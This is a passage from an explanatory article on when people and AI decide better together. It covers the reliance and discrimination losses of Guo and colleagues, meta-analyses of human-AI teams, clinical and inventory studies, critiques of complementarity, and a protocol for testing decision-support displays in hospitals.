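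Real experts have knowledge that no experimenter can describe to them in advance. To apply the standard anyway, Hullman and colleagues suggest recording the expert's own prediction before showing the model's, and treating it as another signal. They also accept that a randomized trial can show that a display improves decisions even if the problem is underspecified. Such a trial is often enough for a hospital to choose between two displays, but the hospital needs the stricter standard before it blames doctors for poor decisions.

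### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

People can make worse decisions by following the model too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures these losses separately. The method requires the answer the person gave before seeing the model's, the model's answer, the person's final decision, and what turned out to be true.

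1. Find the *baseline*, which is the result of always following the person's first answer or always following the model, whichever is better.
2. Find the benchmark, which is the result of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two answers in each case using all the signals.
3. Among cases where the two answers differ, calculate how often the person's final decision follows the model. This is the person's *reliance level*.
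4. Rank these cases by how much better the model's answer is expected to be. Calculate the result of following the model in the top cases, up to the person's own reliance level. This is the *mis-reliant benchmark*, the best anyone could do while following the model that often.
5. The gap between the benchmark and the mis-reliant benchmark is the *reliance loss*. The gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and the person's actual result is the *discrimination loss*.

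Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is the most that combining the two answers could gain.

In the bedside example, the doctor's first answer is to treat everyone with the sign, which gives a loss of 0.624. The model's answer is to treat nobody, which gives a loss of 0.96. The baseline is therefore 0.624, and the benchmark is 0.47. For a patient with the sign, following the model lowers the expected loss by 2.75 if the score is 0.02 and raises it by 3.5 if the score is 0.30. The table shows five doctors who handle the 196 disagreements differently.

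| Doctor | Follows the model at 0.02 (of 56) | Follows the model at 0.30 (of 140) | Loss per patient | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 56 | 0 | 0.470 | 0 | 0 |
| Never follows | 0 | 0 | 0.624 | 0.154 | 0 |
| Follows too often, but chooses cases well | 56 | 40 | 0.610 | 0.140 | 0 |
| Follows too often and chooses less well | 48 | 48 | 0.660 | 0.140 | 0.050 |
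| Follows at the ideal rate, but at random | 16 | 40 | 0.720 | 0 | 0.250 |

The last doctor follows the model as often as the ideal doctor, in 56 of 196 disagreements, yet has the highest loss. A hospital that monitored only how often its doctors follow the model would find nothing wrong. Pointing out that a low score should overrule the sign would solve the problem, but telling this doctor to trust the model more or less would not.

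The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with written reports. If the analyst treats each report as unique, the ideal decision-maker appears to know every answer, so the estimate is too optimistic. Grouping similar reports gives a cautious estimate if the analyst checks it on cases not used to form the groups. Guo and colleagues recommend calculating both estimates. Their method also assumes that the final decision is either the person's own answer or the AI's, so it doesn't suit forecasts, where people can settle on a number in between.

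Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three published experiments. In the first, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than people that even an ideal user would have gained only slightly by considering people's judgments as well as the AI's. With almost every display, people did worse than the AI alone, but because the task left them so little room to improve on it, this was not evidence against the displays. The experiment could still be used to compare displays. People who were shown the AI's accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it than people who were shown a heatmap of important words, though the two groups had similar losses from relying on the AI too much or too little.

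The second experiment, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, used multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People using the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow it too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the missed gain came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a better design would help people recognize those questions.

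In the third study, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction and people who saw it from the start. According to the reanalysis, answering first brought people's reliance on the AI closer to the ideal level but made them slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

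### Results across many experiments

Results vary widely between experiments, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). They did worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

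| Experiments | Person and AI together, compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

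Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative ability with a study in which the interface and the AI's accuracy (73%) were the same across tasks. People alone correctly classified 55% of hotel reviews and 81% of bird photographs. With the AI, they correctly classified 69% of the reviews, fewer than the AI alone, and 90% of the photographs, more than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. But people who are poor at a task may also have little to add, as the reanalysis of Lai and Tan's hotel reviews suggests. The meta-analysis cannot separate these explanations because it does not estimate how well an ideal user could have done in each experiment.

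It also covers only the tasks that researchers chose to study, and the results varied far more than chance would explain. It is good evidence that a person and an AI deciding together often do no better than the better of the two alone, but it is weak evidence about any particular design.

The poor results may be partly due to the conditions of the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the same results and found that only ten of the 74 papers had told participants the outcomes in any condition. When people got explanations but no outcomes, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. When people got both, the combination did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty interval for that gain included zero. None of the experiments randomly varied whether people learned the outcomes, so other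 differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

Newer AI has not changed the overall findings. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating follow-up to the 2024 meta-analysis, finds that people with AI outperform people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 results. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI performed 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

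Some studies find larger benefits. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and they did better with either of two older language models. People working with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers.

### How disagreements must end

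In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (October 2026), Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi give exact conditions for complementarity in yes-or-no decisions. For each case, they record whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right.

If the person and the AI always keep an answer they agree on, only their disagreements affect whether the combination is more accurate than either alone. The combination beats the AI exactly when people overrule it rightly more often than wrongly. It beats the person exactly when the AI corrects more of the person's errors than it causes. Complementarity requires both conditions. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the first condition is enough, because any combination that beats the AI also beats the person.

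People sometimes reject an answer that they and the model both gave. The analyst increases both sums by the number of cases where this corrected a wrong answer and reduces them by the number where it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

These conditions only describe results already recorded, so they cannot predict whether a new design will work, but they show where an existing one fails. Campagner and colleagues applied them to seven sets of clinical data in which doctors answered before and after seeing an AI's advice. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their counts, show what doctors did when either their first answer or the AI's was right, but not both.

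| Task | Doctor alone | AI alone | Together | Kept own right answer | Switched to AI's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |
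| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |

The combination beat both the doctors and the AI only in the last three tasks, where the doctors were more accurate than the AI. In the four failures, the doctors lost by sticking to their own wrong answers when the AI was right, much as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the model too little weight. A stronger AI makes this habit more harmful because it is right in more of the disagreements. The counts fit this explanation better than the "dominance trap" proposed by Campagner and colleagues, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Doctors in those four tasks were still correcting the AI, keeping at least 85% of their right answers when it was wrong.

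Answering first may have made the doctors more reluctant to change their answers, and five of the seven tasks used a simulated AI. The conditions also count all errors equally, so a hospital should weight each case by the loss an error would cause before adding up the cases.

### When the group gains but no individual does

An average over people can show complementarity even if no individual achieves it. Suppose one planner scores 40 alone, another scores 80, and the AI scores 60. With the AI's help, the weaker planner copies it and scores 60, while the stronger one ignores it and still scores 80. Their average is now 70, higher than the 60 that both the planners alone and the AI alone average. Yet neither planner beat both their own solo score and the AI's. The company could get the same 70 by automating the weaker planner's work and having the stronger one work without the AI.

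In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) looked for gains by individuals in a classroom game in which 69 people ordered stock over many periods. A standard formula recommended order sizes, but it could not account for seasonal demand or lost shipments. In one version, participants saw only the formula's recommendation. In another, they also saw a language model's recommendation and reasoning. In a third, the language model placed the orders, and participants could give it guidance every four periods.

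| Who decides | Average normalized reward |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person with the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model with the formula | 0.482 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance | 0.464 |
| Person with the formula and the language model | 0.534 |

People with both kinds of advice did about 10% better than the language model with the formula or the person with the formula, whichever was better. Ideally, Baek and colleagues would have tested whether individuals gained by having each person play the same game with and without the language model, but anyone who had played once would already know the demand.

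They instead proved a lower limit on the share of people who gain. Suppose that for 70% of people, the better of their own score and the AI's is 50 or less, but only 30% of people score 50 or less when they work with the AI. Then at least 40% of people must do better with the AI than either they or the AI would alone. The limit is the largest gap between these two percentages at any score. It can be calculated from separate groups of people working with and without the AI, and no higher limit can be proved from the same information.

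For the three products in the game, the estimated limits were 60.5%, 30.2% and 35.9%. These figures are probably too high, because each group had only about 20 people and taking the largest of many gaps picks up chance differences. The average individual gain was clearly above zero for only one product. Still, participants ordered more than the language model recommended when shipments went missing and the model failed to detect this, which suggests how people could have added something.

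### Whether relative accuracy is enough

A design can pass all these tests and still be poor. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that complementarity, as researchers usually measure it, is too weak a standard. It lacks a theory of how people and AI should combine their judgments. It can be measured only after the outcomes are known, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to trust the AI or their own judgment about the next patient. Two bad decision-makers can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, and an overall gain can hide harm to a smaller group of patients. The measure also leaves out how large the gain is and how much time, training and attention are needed to achieve it.

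They propose treating complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, meaning that it usually gives adequate results for the task. Other evidence includes whether the model predicts the right thing, whether it has passed tests at other hospitals, and whether the hospital trains its staff, records model versions and investigates errors. A way of working can be reliable without complementarity. For example, deferring to a model that never errs would be reliable, although no team could outperform that model.

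Decision theory already covers part of the criticism, because the loss can include the doctor's time. Ferrario and colleagues accept that the definition extends to measures other than accuracy. If using the score in the bedside example took time that added 0.2 to the loss per patient, this would outweigh the 0.154 reduction the score provides. The objection about smaller groups is harder to address, because an average can hide harm to them. A design that lowers the loss by 0.10 for 90% of patients and raises it by 0.50 for the rest still lowers the average loss by 0.04. The proposal gives no way to weigh the kinds of evidence against each other, so it works better as a checklist than as a rule for choosing a design.

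### A short test protocol

1. **Set the losses first.** Agree on the cost of each kind of error and of the doctor's time, and list the groups of patients to examine separately.
2. **Estimate what is possible.** Use past cases to estimate the baseline and the benchmark. If they are almost equal, find new information or give each case to whichever party is better before testing displays.
3. **Compare five arms.** Test the person alone, the model alone, the person with a plain display, the person with the new design, and a formula that combines the person's unaided answer with the model's. The formula matters because it may do better than any display. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that combining people's and AI systems' diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases was more accurate than using either alone.
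4. **Tell participants enough.** Explain the losses, the base rate and what the model's output means, and let people practice with known outcomes if they will get feedback at work.
5. **Log every step.** Record the first answer and probability, the model's version and output, what the screen showed, the final decision, the reason for any override, the time taken and the eventual outcome. In at least one arm, don't ask for a first answer, to check whether asking changes the decision.
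6. **Find the source of the loss.** If people rely on the model too much or too little, show them how its accuracy compares with their own. If they rely on it in the wrong cases, show them what distinguishes those cases. Then test the revised design on new people and new cases.

The results apply only to the model and mix of cases tested, and even an improvement to the model can make a good design work worse. Suppose an updated model in the bedside example starts using the sign, perhaps because nurses now record it. The model alone could then achieve a loss of 0.47. But a doctor who still multiplies the odds by 7 after seeing the sign would treat the 56 patients whose new score is 0.125, raising the loss to 0.624. The new model would pass a calibration check, but the problem would be visible in the log of overrides. Of the patients whom the doctor treated against the old model's advice, 75%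 were sick, compared with 12.5% of those treated against the new model's advice.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes no longer match the scores | The mix of cases has changed | Recalibrate the model and recalculate the benchmark |
| Overrides are right less often | The model now has the person's information, or the person is less careful | Repeat the audit of who knows what |
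| People switch to the model's answer much more or less often | An update has changed the scores or people's trust | Measure reliance and discrimination losses again |
| Decisions get faster and overrides almost stop | People may have stopped checking | Ask for first answers in a random sample of cases |
| Losses rise in one group of patients | The overall average is hiding a local failure | Test that group separately and consider a different rule for it |

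After every model update, a hospital should repeat the comparison on a small random sample of cases before giving the new version to everyone. It should also keep following up a sample of untreated patients.
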